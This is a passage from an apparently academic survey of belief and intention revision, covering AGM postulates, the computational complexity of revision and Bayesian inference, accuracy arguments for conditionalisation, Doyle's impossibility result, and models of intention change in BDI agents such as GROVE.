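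With 1,000 sentences in strict order, linear revision takes about 1,000 tests. Cut revision takes about 10, because the program can find the cut by repeatedly halving the list, but it also discards every sentence below the cut, even those irrelevant to the new information. A ranking settles which beliefs to give up, as AGM theory requires, and means the program doesn't have to compare a vast number of alternatives.

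Revising beliefs is usually harder than drawing conclusions from them. Ordinary deduction in propositional logic is co-NP-complete. In 1992, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob proved that deciding what follows from revised beliefs is Π₂ᵖ-complete for full meet base revision and for methods by Alexander Borgida, Ken Satoh and Marianne Winslett that compare possible situations. Π₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "for every X, is there a Y?", and most computer scientists believe it is strictly harder than co-NP. Mukesh Dalal's method, which moves to the situations that differ from the old ones in the fewest basic facts, is easier and needs only about log₂ n tests. Almeida and Casals describe AGM revision as "generally co-NP-complete", which understates the difficulty of most of these methods.

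The survey's figure fits some restricted cases. If the sentences are all simple rules such as "if a and b, then c", a program can quickly test them for consistency. In the question "for every X, is there a Y?", checking whether there is a Y then becomes easy, and full meet base revision drops to co-NP-complete. Later in the survey, Almeida and Casals also mention results higher up the polynomial hierarchy, to which Π₂ᵖ belongs.

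A sequence of revisions need not be much harder than a single one. In *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions*, Eiter and Gottlob (1993) study questions such as "if p₁ were true, then if p₂ were true, would q be?" These correspond to successive revisions, and answering them is still Π₂ᵖ-complete. If negations can appear between the steps, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Paolo Liberatore reported in 2023 that most of the mixed sequences of revisions and contractions he studied need only a polynomial number of satisfiability tests.

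All these results concern the worst case. A program may revise a large base quickly if few of its sentences interact.

### From postulates to working programs

Almeida and Casals compare the early systems with the later AGM postulates and find that STRIPS, a planning program from 1971, anticipated two of them, Success and Inclusion. Each action in STRIPS has a list of facts to add and a list to delete, and all other facts stay as they were. The match is loose, however, because STRIPS tracks changes in the world. Learning that a flight has moved to another airport differs from learning that it was always going to leave from there, and theorists now treat the first case separately, as belief update.

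Doyle's system meets Success for premises, since every acceptable labelling marks a premise as "in". Besides Vacuity, it fails three other postulates unless the problem solver compensates. It violates Closure because a conclusion counts as a belief only if the system has recorded a justification for it. It can violate Consistency because it holds two contradictory sentences until the problem solver marks the conflict. It can also violate Extensionality because it treats equivalent sentences as unrelated nodes.

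Almeida and Casals propose using AGM theory as the specification and the older systems as the implementation. For kernel contraction, a truth maintenance system could trace every recorded derivation of the unwanted belief, list the assumptions behind each, and discard any list that contains all of a shorter one. The remaining lists are the kernels among the recorded derivations, and an incision function can then choose which assumptions to remove.

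Another of their proposals does not work as they describe it. They suggest counting a sentence as believed if its probability in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies, is above a threshold such as 0.9. They state that the network's structure prevents inconsistent beliefs. But in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so the program would believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one will win.

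The incision function still needs preferences. Almeida and Casals suggest that a program could prompt users for them, learn them from data, apply rules of thumb from the field, or treat beliefs with more or stronger justifications as more entrenched. The last option is the easiest to automate, but a program that counts justifications could give ten copies of the same outdated timetable more weight than one correct ticket. Some tools for repairing ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts, show an expert the smallest sets of statements that produce a contradiction and let her decide which statements to change.

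Programs can also save time by approximating, for example by stopping a consistency test before it finishes. If the program then assumes that the sentences are consistent, it may keep a contradiction and violate Consistency, but if it assumes that they are inconsistent, it may drop beliefs even though the news is compatible with them, which violates Vacuity. Almeida and Casals say that researchers do not yet understand well how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. They also call for systematic comparisons between truth maintenance systems and modern programs for testing satisfiability, which have been optimised for decades.

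### Tennant's dependency networks

In *Changes of Mind* (2012), the philosopher Neil Tennant tried to provide both a norm and an algorithm for belief revision. He represents an agent's beliefs as a finite network of sentences connected by steps of inference. An agent who accepts all the premises of a step must accept its conclusion, and she may accept a sentence only if it is the conclusion of a step whose premises she accepts. A sentence that needs no further support is the conclusion of a step with no premises.

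To give up a belief, the agent first rejects it. She must then reject at least one premise of every step that leads to it, or she would have to accept it again. She also rejects any sentence that no longer has an accepted step leading to it, and repeats the process until the network meets both conditions. Tennant favours the possible results that do the least damage to the network. He wrote computer programs for the procedure and proved that the underlying decision problem is NP-complete.

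Tennant's account applies its norm to something a computer can store, unlike AGM theory. It also avoids the trouble with Recovery, as belief bases do, because no step leads from "Cleopatra had a child" to "Cleopatra had a son and a daughter".

The woman with the missing parcel still has to choose for herself which premise to reject. Her network contains one step, from p and "if p then q" to q, so she has to give up one or the other. If neither premise depends on other beliefs, rejecting either does the same damage, and the algorithm needs a further preference to choose between them. The network also contains only the steps she has recorded, so she can meet all of Tennant's conditions while her beliefs contradict each other in a way she has not yet worked out.

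## Can maximising value or accuracy decide which beliefs to change?

Tennant's algorithm and AGM theory both rely on preferences that the believer must supply. An economist would suggest the norm of value maximisation, under which a revision should yield the available belief state with the highest value or expected value. Doyle (1990) applied this norm to beliefs in *Rational Belief Revision* and revised the argument in a conference paper with the same title (Doyle 1991).

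### Doyle's preferences among belief states

Doyle begins by asking why a believer should keep as many old beliefs as she can. Logic gives her no reason to, because it concerns only whether beliefs are consistent and complete and whether inferences are sound. He thinks the reason is economic, because beliefs help people act and take effort to acquire, so discarding them is wasteful. But some beliefs are more valuable than others, and a few may have negative value.

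He therefore has the agent rank whole belief states. Her ranking must be transitive and complete, meaning that she can compare any two states. To revise by A, she considers every part of her old beliefs that is consistent with A, adds A to each, and adopts one of the results she ranks highest.

Doyle's approach differs from revision by entrenchment in how it handles ties. If the woman with the missing parcel ranks her two candidate explanations equally, AGM theory has her suspend judgment between them. Doyle lets her pick either one, even by tossing a coin. He defends this with the story of the tiger behind the door, in which a man who refuses to take a view will die. But the man only has to open a door, and he can open the left one while thinking there is an even chance that the tiger is behind it.

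Doyle's agent may also give up more than consistency demands. His example is Winston Smith in *1984*, who would be better off not knowing certain facts, because he faces torture if he reveals that he knows them and he cannot keep pretending that he doesn't. An agent with preferences like these is guaranteed to satisfy only three of the eight AGM postulates for contraction: she ends up with a belief set, adds no new beliefs, and loses the belief she set out to lose.

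Doyle states that all eight postulates hold again if the agent removes no more than she must, by choosing only among remainders, or if she always prefers believing more to believing less. Both results need a small repair. She must break ties the same way every time, and her preference for believing more must be strict. Doyle's wording of the preference condition also covers an agent who doesn't care what she believes and so could drop beliefs at random. With these repairs, choosing a single remainder still leaves a contradicted believer with an opinion about everything.

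### Why no rule can combine every set of criteria

People rarely have a complete ranking of belief states. Doyle lists the criteria they use, such as preferring beliefs that are more specific, more recent, more probable or from a higher authority. Each criterion leaves some beliefs unranked, and the criteria can conflict. Someone who expects Quakers to be pacifists and Republicans not to be has to decide whether to expect Richard Nixon, who was both, to be a pacifist.

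The agent could avoid conflicts by putting all her beliefs in one strict order, as in linear base revision. But Doyle shows that this can make her lose far more value than she keeps. Suppose she has 1,001 beliefs of almost equal worth, and has to give up either the top one or all the others. If she follows the strict order, she keeps the top one and discards a thousand beliefs that are nearly as good.

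He therefore asks for a general rule that turns any set of criteria into one overall ranking, and sets five conditions:

- The rule accepts any rankings, complete or incomplete, and returns a transitive one.
- If some criterion prefers one state to another and no criterion prefers the reverse, the overall ranking prefers it too.
- The overall order of two states depends only on how the criteria order those two.
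- No single criterion always prevails.
- If any criterion compares two states, the overall ranking compares them.

Majority voting among the criteria fails these conditions, as the parcel can show. Suppose the woman applies three criteria to her options:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Post is slow | Parcel left late | No view |
| Recency | Parcel left late | No view | Post is slow |
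| Caution | No view | Post is slow | Parcel left late |

"Post is slow" ranks above "parcel left late" on two of the three criteria, "parcel left late" ranks above "no view" on two, and "no view" ranks above "post is slow" on two, so the majority ranking is circular.

Doyle proves that every other rule fails too if there are more than two options. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that no rule for combining complete rankings of three or more options can meet the first four conditions. If all the criteria are complete, the fifth condition makes the overall ranking complete, so a rule that met Doyle's conditions would contradict Arrow's result. Doyle uses the third condition to extend the result to incomplete rankings.

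In his 1990 abstract he concludes that there is "no universal method" of rational belief revision, but in the 1991 version he says only that there is unlikely to be one. The later wording is better, because the theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of criteria. An agent who already has a complete ranking can revise by it. Others can put their criteria in a fixed order of priority, which gives up the fourth condition, or use a rule that works only for the kinds of criteria they have. The third condition also excludes information about how strongly a criterion favours one state over another. An agent who can score belief states on a common numerical scale can add up the scores, and the theorem does not apply to her.

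### Levi and the value of information

Levi proposes such a scale for giving up beliefs. According to *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006), he counts both truth and information when an agent adds beliefs, but only information when she removes them. This makes sense from the agent's point of view, because a new belief might be false, while giving up a belief adds nothing that could be false. In *Mild contraction* (2004), Levi argues that she should judge a contraction by the value of the information it loses.

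Informational value is different from the amount of information. The woman's belief that either her parcel will arrive by Thursday or it is raining in Lima adds to what she believes, but it answers no question she cares about. Levi allows a belief set to shrink without losing value, so she can give up this belief without losing any, and she avoids ending up with an opinion about the weather in Lima. If two contractions tie for the smallest loss of value, Levi tells her to suspend judgment between them, whereas Doyle would let her choose either one.

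Arló-Costa and Levi's *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value* describes mild contraction, an operation that minimises this loss and also preserves every belief more entrenched than the one given up. But mild contraction coincides with Rott and Pagnucco's severe withdrawal, so the example of the scholar's car and *The Tempest* is a problem for it too.

The value of a belief is also a questionable guide to whether it is true. The woman might find her belief about the speed of the post more valuable than her belief about Monday, because it applies to every parcel she will ever receive. If she keeps it for that reason, she must conclude that this parcel did not leave on Monday, and she now suspects the sender because a general belief was useful to her. Levi could reply that she had been certain of both beliefs, so she could not choose between them by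 probability. But most people are surer of some beliefs than of others, so this reply does not apply to them.

### What stops an agent from believing what suits it?

Doyle's theory does not exclude wishful thinking, since an agent's preferences among belief states may have any source, including comfort. In *Choosing Your Beliefs*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2007) give goals a smaller role, letting an agent consult them only to choose among revisions she has equal reason to accept.

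They imagine a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal policy and higher public spending would each reduce unemployment, and that lower unemployment would get him re-elected. A trustworthy adviser then convinces him that a liberal policy will not get him re-elected. He must now stop believing either that the policy reduces unemployment or that lower unemployment would get him re-elected. He values re-election at 100 and avoiding higher spending at 10.

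| Belief he gives up | What he then does | Value if lower unemployment wins elections | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A liberal policy reduces unemployment | Raises spending | 100 | 0 |
| Lower unemployment wins elections | Nothing | 10 | 10 |

Boella and colleagues recommend giving up the first belief, because only then does he have a chance of re-election. They distinguish this from wishful thinking, in which he would keep the first belief because he would like liberal policies to work. Similarly, someone who would like today to be a public holiday gains nothing by believing it, since her belief does not affect the calendar. But if she wants to eat at a restaurant that may be closed for a holiday, believing it is an ordinary day at least leads her to go there.

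This distinction is hard to make precise. Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009), in *The role of goals in belief selection*, compare three rules for choosing a belief. A cautious rule looks at the worst result of each option, a rule they call "Wishful Thinking" at the best result, and a neutral rule compares every result of one option with every result of the other. In the politician's case, the cautious rule favours doing nothing, the neutral rule gives a tie, and only "Wishful Thinking" selects the revision they had defended as rational. If re-election is his only goal, the neutral rule as they define it also selects this revision, although they report another tie.

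The rules leave out probability, so they cannot distinguish a sensible gamble from a wishful one. Raising spending has the higher expected value if there is more than a 10% chance that lower unemployment wins elections. A politician who thinks the chance is one in five can therefore raise spending without believing that lower unemployment wins elections. Boella and colleagues treat beliefs as a shortcut for agents that cannot weigh every possibility at once, and such an agent may have to settle on a belief before it can act. An agent with credences can use evidence to judge how likely each possibility is and use its goals only to decide what to do.

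### Conditionalisation and expected accuracy

The standard norm for changing credences is conditionalisation, on which an agent who learns only E should adopt, as her new credence in H, her old credence in H given E. In *Justifying conditionalisation*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) argue that rationality requires this because an agent who cares only about accuracy should expect conditionalisation to give her the most accurate credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces such arguments to decision theory, where philosophers use expected utility to justify norms for choosing actions.

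Ann sees a red sky before 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The night before she looks at the sky, her credence in rain is 0.3, and she can compare several plans. One measure of inaccuracy is squared error, the square of the difference between her credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If she ignores the sky, she expects a squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she conditionalises, her credence will be 0.63 if the sky is red and 0.06 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.10, if it is not.

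| Plan | Credence if red | Credence if not red | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the sky | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Ignore the prior | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| Move half as far as conditionalisation requires | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.159 |
| Conditionalise | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.143 |

The two middle plans resemble the mistakes that Simon reported, in which people neglected prior probabilities or moved their estimates too little.

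No other plan has a lower expected squared error than conditionalisation. Suppose Ann's old credence in rain given a certain sky is p, and she plans to adopt credence x when she sees that sky. Her expected squared error is then p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term does not depend on her plan, and the second is smallest when x equals p, as conditionalisation requires. The same is true for every sky she might see.

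A similar proof works for practical value. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents Brown's argument about an agent who will use her new credences to choose an action. By her current credences, no updating plan has higher expected utility than conditionalisation, and in some cases every other plan has lower expected utility. Ann therefore has a practical reason to conditionalise even if she cares more about her picnic than about the truth.

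The accuracy argument depends on how accuracy is measured. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.63 in rain and measures error as the plain distance from the truth. She would expect an error of about 0.47 if she kept that credence and 0.37 if she became certain of rain, so she would have a reason to become certain without any further evidence. Greaves and Wallace avoid this by requiring a measure on which an agent expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others.

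The argument also assumes that her credence in a claim does not affect whether the claim is true. Suppose a gymnast's chance of landing a jump equals her confidence that she will land it. If her confidence is x, her expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is zero when x is either 0 or 1. If she cared only about accuracy, she would be as happy to be certain of failure as to be certain of success.

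### From a plan to a change of mind

*An Accuracy‐Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* points out that the standard defence concerns what an agent should expect "before the evidence is in". Suppose Ann calculates one night that conditionalising will minimise her expected error, and so plans to move to a credence of 0.63 if she sees a red sky. When she sees one the next morning, her credence jumps to 0.8 instead. By her new credence, moving to 0.63 has an expected squared error of about 0.19 and staying at 0.8 has one of 0.16, so she now expects to be more accurate if she doesn't follow her plan.

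The accuracy-dominance argument strengthens the case for planning to conditionalise. If an agent's plan departs from conditionalisation, some other combination of initial credences and plan would have been more accurate in total, whatever happened. But this still compares combinations she could have had before she saw the evidence.

The argument needs another premise to show that Ann should move to 0.63 this morning. It could add, for example, that rational agents carry out their earlier plans unless they have reason to reconsider, but Hedden rejects any fundamental norm of this kind. He could still say that 0.8 is wrong if her present evidence, including what she remembers about red skies and rainy days, supports only 0.63. But then her evidence determines what she should believe now, regardless of what she planned last night.

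### Computing the new credence

Neither argument gives Ann a method for finding the number. With one hypothesis and one observation, she can calculate it on paper. A doctor considering a total of 40 diseases and symptoms, each present or absent, faces 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A Bayesian network can store the probabilities compactly by recording only the direct influences between factors. But the doctor still has to work out how likely each disease is given the symptoms.

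Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve satisfiability efficiently. Any formula of propositional logic can be turned into a network in which a fair coin toss sets each variable and a further node is true exactly when the formula is. The probability that this node is true is above zero only if some assignment makes the formula true, so computing that probability also settles whether the formula is satisfiable.

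In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that even approximating a conditional probability to within a fixed margin of less than one half is NP-hard. But these are worst-case results, and fast exact methods exist for some networks, including those in which at most one path connects any two nodes.

An agent can also estimate the new credence by sampling. Ann could simulate many days using her old credences, discard those without a red sky, and calculate what fraction of the rest are rainy. In 1,000 simulated days she would expect about 380 red skies, 240 of them followed by rain. Thomas Griffiths, Edward Vul and Adam Sanborn suggested in 2012 that such algorithms could connect two of Marr's levels by explaining how a mind with limited resources might approximate the answers that probability theory prescribes.

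Sampling is only certain to reach the prescribed credence in the limit, as the number of samples grows without end. If Ann bases her credence on n simulated days with the same sky as the real one, her expected squared error is the 0.143 of exact conditionalisation multiplied by 1 + 1/n:

| Matching samples | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 |
| 2 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.190 |
| 10 | 0.157 |
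| 100 | 0.144 |

If she draws only one or two samples, she would do better to ignore the sky. With three, looking improves her accuracy, and going from 10 samples to 100 improves it only slightly more. She violates conditionalisation almost every time, but how many samples she should draw depends on what else she could do with the time. Theories of bounded optimality address this question.

Rare evidence makes this method slow. If only one simulated day in a thousand matches what Ann has seen, she needs about 10,000 simulations to get 10 useful samples. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid this waste by starting from one possibility that fits the evidence and repeatedly making small random changes to it. Over a long run, they visit each possibility roughly in proportion to its probability. But the early samples depend on the starting point, so if an agent stops too soon, her credence will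 partly depend on it too.

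## What makes a change of intentions rational?

Minimal change and value maximisation can conflict, because the best plan available may differ greatly from the old one. Grant and colleagues resolve this conflict for intentions by putting value maximisation first. When an agent's beliefs, desires, values or costs change, it should find the sets of intentions with the highest benefit. If several sets tie, it should choose the one closest to what it intended before.

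### Recipes, values and costs

Their model describes a BDI agent, one modelled by its beliefs, desires and intentions. The beliefs form a belief set, and the desires are a finite list of sentences the agent would like to be true. An intention is a recipe, which pairs an action with its result, such as ⟨take the bus, be at the airport⟩. A value function gives a number to every set of desires, and a cost function gives one to every set of actions whose cost the agent knows. Then

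benefit = value of the desires that the intended results would satisfy − cost of the intended actions

The functions apply to sets because the value or cost of a set is not always the sum of the values or costs of its members. The man in Paris values being in London at 1,000, no longer being hungry at 35 and a good meal at 45, but he values all three together at 1,100, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate values.

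A rational agent meets five axioms:

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A1 | The agent's beliefs are consistent |
| A2 | The agent believes it can carry out each intended action with the intended result |
| A3 | The intended results are consistent with each other |
| A4 | The agent does not already believe that any intended result is true |
| A5 | No other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a higher benefit |

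An agent that meets the first four is "weakly rational". Its plan can be foolish, as long as it is possible and not redundant.

### From Paris to London

The man can take a bus to the airport for 20 or a taxi for 50, and his flight costs 500. Eating at home or buying a takeaway costs 20. A meal at the airport costs 50, or 40 if he comes by taxi, and only the taxi gets him there early enough to eat it.

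| Intentions | Value | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, airport meal, flight | 1,100 | 590 | 510 |
| Bus, takeaway, flight | 1,035 | 540 | 495 |
| Bus, eating at home, flight | 1,035 | 540 | 495 |
| Bus, flight | 1,000 | 520 | 480 |
| Eating at home | 35 | 20 | 15 |

He therefore plans to take the taxi. If the fare rose by 15, this plan would tie with the two below it, and he would keep it because it preserves all three of his old intentions. If the fare rose by 16, he would have to give up both the taxi and the airport meal to gain one unit of benefit. Minimal change only breaks ties in this model, so it cannot outweigh even the smallest gain.

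Grant and colleagues argue for small changes on practical grounds. They take less effort, the agent already knows most of the plan, and other people can predict what it will do. But these benefits could count towards the value of a plan instead of only breaking ties. If the man would lose 20 in time and trouble by cancelling the taxi, he should keep it unless the fare rose by more than 35. Value maximisation would then favour small changes by itself, to the extent that they have such benefits.

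If his wife insists that he take the bus, Grant and colleagues say he buys a takeaway to eat on the way. But by their own figures, eating at home before he leaves is just as good, since both plans have a benefit of 495. Under the minimal-change norm, the better plan is the one that keeps more of the old intentions or, if those counts are equal, the one with fewer intentions overall. Both plans keep only the flight and contain three intentions, so the two norms together leave a tie.

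When two plans tie, the model lets an agent choose either. A finer measure of closeness might favour the takeaway because, like the airport meal, he would eat it during the journey. Counting also makes closeness depend on how someone has divided a plan into recipes, much as which beliefs survive depends on the sentences in a belief base. A new plan that keeps one long recipe loses to an equally good plan that keeps two short ones, but the first plan would win if the designer had written the long recipe as three.

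The example has a more serious problem, because the original plan violates A4. The intended result of the flight is "if he is at the airport, he will be in London", which is a material conditional in the model. The man's belief that he is not at the airport entails this conditional, so he cannot intend it under A4. Without the flight, the best he can do is stay in Paris and eat, for a benefit of 15.

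Writing the result as "he is in London" and making presence at the airport a precondition would not solve this. In the model, preconditions must hold now, and one intended action cannot bring about the precondition of another, so the flight would fail A2 while he was still at home. Adding times would work, because believing that he is not at the airport now does not commit him to "if he is at the airport at noon, he will be in London by two". But Grant and colleagues deliberately leave time out of their model.

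### Changing a belief, a desire or an intention

Grant and colleagues give separate postulates for adding and removing beliefs, desires and intentions, and for changing values and costs. Each set requires the agent to end up rational, to change its intentions no more than rationality requires, and to leave most other things unchanged. For example, suppose the man's colleague promises to take him to a fine restaurant when he arrives. He now believes that being in London will bring him a good meal, so the taxi is no longer worth its cost. Taking the bus and getting a takeaway now has a benefit of 560, as does eating at home and then taking the bus. The old plan still has a benefit of 510.

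The postulates for adding a belief leave desires unchanged. When the colleague calls to say that she has left London, the man should stop wanting to go because of what he has just learned, but the model has no link from the belief to the desire. Grant and colleagues treat the call as an instruction to remove the desire, after which he intends to eat at home or buy a takeaway. He would reach the same intentions if he still wanted to go but bad weather had grounded the flight. The model calculates what he should intend once he has lost the desire, but does not explain why he should lose it.

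An agent can also receive an instruction to adopt a particular intention. The postulates cover four ways of making that intention rational. In these examples, the man starts with the bus, the takeaway and the flight, and expects the restaurant meal:

| What he may change besides his intentions | Instruction | Benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | His wife asks him to eat at home if that is just as good | 560 |
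| Beliefs | She asks him to buy their son a birthday present, and he comes to believe that he can | 580 |
| Costs | His boss tells him to take a taxi, which he now counts as free | 580 |
| Desires and values | His boss tells him to call a customer, and he adds a desire for the resulting meeting | 1,610 |

In the second case, minimal change breaks a tie. Buying the present would be equally beneficial if he ate at home, but he keeps his plan to get a takeaway because he already intended it.

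In the last case, the postulates give the new desire a value of 1,100, as much as all his old desires together. The rise to 1,610 doesn't mean the call has made him better off, because he now measures value differently. Grant and colleagues admit that the figure of 1,100 is arguably arbitrary. They also say the method always works if he knows the cost of the action, believes he can do it and does not already believe its result. But if the call cost 1,200, he would do better to leave it out even after adding the desire. Giving the desire a higher value would make the call rational again, which shows how easily an agent that may rewrite its values can satisfy A5. Whether such a change could itself be rational is a question about final goals.

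### How hard it is to find the best intentions

Finding an agent's best intentions is difficult even when an oracle revises its beliefs. Grant and colleagues prove that deciding whether a weakly rational agent could do better is NP-complete, so checking that its intentions are optimal is co-NP-complete.

The proof turns a logical formula into a planning problem. For each variable, the agent has one action that makes it true and another that makes it false. The agent's desires are the clauses of the formula. Satisfying all of them has a value of 1, and anything less has a value of 0. Choosing both actions for the same variable subtracts 1 from the value. The agent can therefore improve on doing nothing only by finding an assignment that makes the whole formula true.

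The algorithm lists every set of recipes the agent believes it can carry out, keeps the rational sets, applies the test of minimal change and picks one of those that remain. The man in Paris believes he can carry out seven recipes, including a phone call, so the algorithm has 128 sets to check. With 30 recipes, it would have more than a billion.

They would like a faster method, but an example with two actions shows why it is hard to narrow the search in advance. Depending on which belief the agent adds or removes, it may intend both actions, either one or neither. A small change in belief can make any set of actions best, because benefit depends on the whole balance of values and costs.

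Working BDI programs avoid this search. One of the first, PRS, had a library of plans, each with conditions that made it a candidate. The programmer wrote further plans for choosing among the candidates. Its successor AgentSpeak left the choice to a selection function that the programmer supplied. A later system, JAM, gave each plan a utility and selected the candidate with the highest utility. All three have a mechanism, but in the first two the programmer decides what counts as a good choice.

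In 2007, Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge took a more theoretical approach to procedures. According to Grant and colleagues, this work provided algorithms for updating an agent's mental state and a logic for describing the states involved. Wooldridge then co-wrote the 2010 paper, which starts from the conditions a revision should meet and gives only the exhaustive search as a way to meet them.

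### Keeping beliefs and intentions coherent

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, illustrate what can go wrong with a procedure that lacks a suitable standard. They imagine three versions of a household robot called Bobby:

- The first puts each new order on top of a pile and starts on it at once. It sets out to buy beer, turns back to clean the house and then leaves to clear snow off a car, so it finishes nothing.
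- The second puts off every task until the last moment. An open bridge delays it on the way to the shop, which has closed by the time it arrives.
- The third can schedule tasks but not reschedule them. It agrees to go shopping at two, then starts cleaning at noon. The cleaning takes three hours, so nobody gets dinner.

In their model, an intention is an action with a time attached. They follow Yoav Shoham, who in 2009 described intention revision as database management. A planner chooses what to do, and a database keeps the resulting intentions coherent with the agent's beliefs. When the planner adds an intention, the database must accommodate it without changing any beliefs except those about the agent's own plans. This rules out one kind of wishful thinking, in which Bobby concludes that he has enough money because he intends to go shopping.

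An intention supports further beliefs about the future, which van Zee and colleagues call weak beliefs. If Bobby intends to buy food, he can expect to have it and plan to cook. If he then learns that he has no money, he must drop the intention to buy food, then the expectation of having it, then the intention to cook. Under the database's rules, he can intend to buy the food without believing he can afford it, as long as he doesn't believe he can't. This lets him make plans before he has settled every detail.

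Coherence is a very permissive condition, however. It requires only that some course of action would work, whether or not the agent would want to take it. Suppose Bobby has enough money for food or cleaning equipment but not both, and intends to buy food now and equipment later. His intentions can still be coherent if he could rob a bank in between. If that is the only way to make both purchases, the database may even imply that he will do it. Van Zee and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

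They prove a representation theorem for the joint revision of beliefs and intentions, based on Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon's 1991 theorem for beliefs. *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments* (2024), by Motamed, Alechina and colleagues, extends this kind of result to actions with uncertain outcomes. In their example, Theo has $5 and intends to go to a concert tomorrow. If he goes to the ticket office today, he has at least a 90% chance of getting in, but will have spent his money. If he stays at home, he has at most a 1% chance of receiving a free ticket. He then forms a new intention to buy a $5 drink tomorrow.

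Theo could have both the concert and the drink by staying at home and being lucky, but Motamed and colleagues doubt that a rational agent should rely on luck. They call beliefs and intentions θ-coherent if, in some environment that fits the beliefs, some way of acting would achieve the intentions with a probability greater than a threshold θ. With a threshold of 0, Theo can intend to have both, but with a threshold of 0.05 he has to give up the concert.

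Their main postulates for revising intentions resemble those of AGM theory:

- If the agent carries out its revised intentions, it expects to carry out the new one.
- If the old and new intentions are coherent together, it keeps both.
- If the new intention is coherent with its beliefs, so are the revised intentions.

Three more postulates correspond to Extensionality, Superexpansion and Subexpansion. A seventh ensures that each old intention has only finitely many fallback positions. The representation theorem shows that an operation satisfies all seven if and only if it ranks the likely outcomes of the agent's possible policies in finitely many levels, each describable by a formula, and moves to the best level compatible with the new intention.

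Unlike the constructions behind AGM theory, this one comes with a procedure. The agent needs a list of progressively weaker versions of its old intention, and then takes these steps:

1. It checks that the new intention is coherent with its beliefs. If it is not, the procedure returns a contradiction.
2. It tests whether the new intention is coherent together with the full old intention.
3. If not, it tests the next weaker version, and so on down the list.
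4. It adopts the new intention together with the first version that passes, or alone if none does.

If Theo's list goes straight from "attend the concert tomorrow" to no commitment, he ends up intending only to buy the drink. If it includes "attend a concert this month", he may also keep that intention. The list therefore serves as an entrenchment ordering, and the theorem does not supply the list. Each coherence test is also computationally demanding. Motamed and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always decide coherence, but their upper bound on the memory required grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas.

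Two features of the theory make it hard to accept as a full account of rational intentions. The first is that ignorance makes coherence easier to achieve, because an intention needs to be likely in only one environment that fits the agent's beliefs. If Theo had no idea how often the venue sends out free tickets, his beliefs would fit a world in which they always arrive, so he could rationally intend to stay at home, see the concert and buy the drink. The second is that a coherent new intention always replaces any old ones that conflict with it. Theo must give up the concert for a beer, even if he would much rather hear the band. The theory could be defended, as Success in AGM theory can, by saying that it applies only after he has decided on the beer. It would then leave out the decision itself, which Grant and colleagues use benefit to assess.

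### Setting goals aside

Once Theo has dropped the concert, finding another $5 in his coat would not bring the intention back, because the revision starts from what he now intends. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, avoid this by making a blocked goal inactive instead of deleting it. Their agent ranks its goals, which may conflict, by priority. At each step it goes down the list and chooses every goal that is compatible with its knowledge and with the goals already chosen.

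In their example, an agent wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order. She knows that a PhD would rule out both wealth and happiness, but that she can be both rich and happy, so she pursues those two goals and leaves the PhD inactive. If she learned that she could never be rich, by the same rule she would pursue the PhD and set happiness aside, without anyone having to give her the PhD goal again. Grant and colleagues' model can also recover abandoned plans, since the man in Paris still wants to be in London when the weather grounds his flight.

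Khan and Lespérance say that their agent maximises her utility, but this is true only if each goal is worth more to her than all the lower goals combined. Otherwise, giving up happiness for a PhD could leave her worse off, particularly if happiness were only slightly less important to her than the PhD. Their procedure is the same as linear base revision, so Doyle's objection applies: one item at the top can displace a thousand that are nearly as good. Using values and costs instead avoids this problem, but the agent then has to compare whole sets of intentions again.

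### GROVE

In the 2021 doctoral thesis *GROVE*, Leask tries to give BDI programs a way to make that comparison. Leask argues that theories of intention revision usually define rationality without giving a method that a program could run, while practical systems usually meet only some of the theories' conditions. GROVE is meant to provide both a definition of rationality and a method that programs can run, using structures BDI programmers already work with.

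One of these structures is the goal-plan tree. At the root is a goal, below it are the alternative plans for achieving it, and below each plan are its steps, some of which may be goals with plans of their own. GROVE chooses a course of action in four stages:

1. It derives traces from each tree. A trace is one complete way of achieving the goal, written as a sequence of steps.
2. It combines traces for different goals into interleavings, which are single sequences that keep the steps of each trace in order.
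3. It discards the interleavings that the agent could not execute.
4. It ranks the rest by preference and selects one of the best.

The man in Paris can serve as an example, with preference measured by benefit. He has two traces for reaching London, bus then flight and taxi then flight. He has three one-step traces for satisfying his hunger: eating at home, buying a takeaway and eating at the airport. That makes six pairs of traces. In each pair, the meal can come before, between or after the two steps of the journey, so there are 18 interleavings.

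Suppose he can eat at home or buy the takeaway only before he leaves, and can eat at the airport only between a taxi ride and his flight. Five interleavings remain, and the best is taxi, airport meal, flight. The original model's problem with A4 does not arise, because he reaches the airport before he boards and nobody has to write the flight's result as a conditional. If he cannot take the taxi, two interleavings tie at 495, but a preference over whole sequences could separate them. For instance, he might prefer to eat later, and an unordered set of intentions cannot represent that preference.

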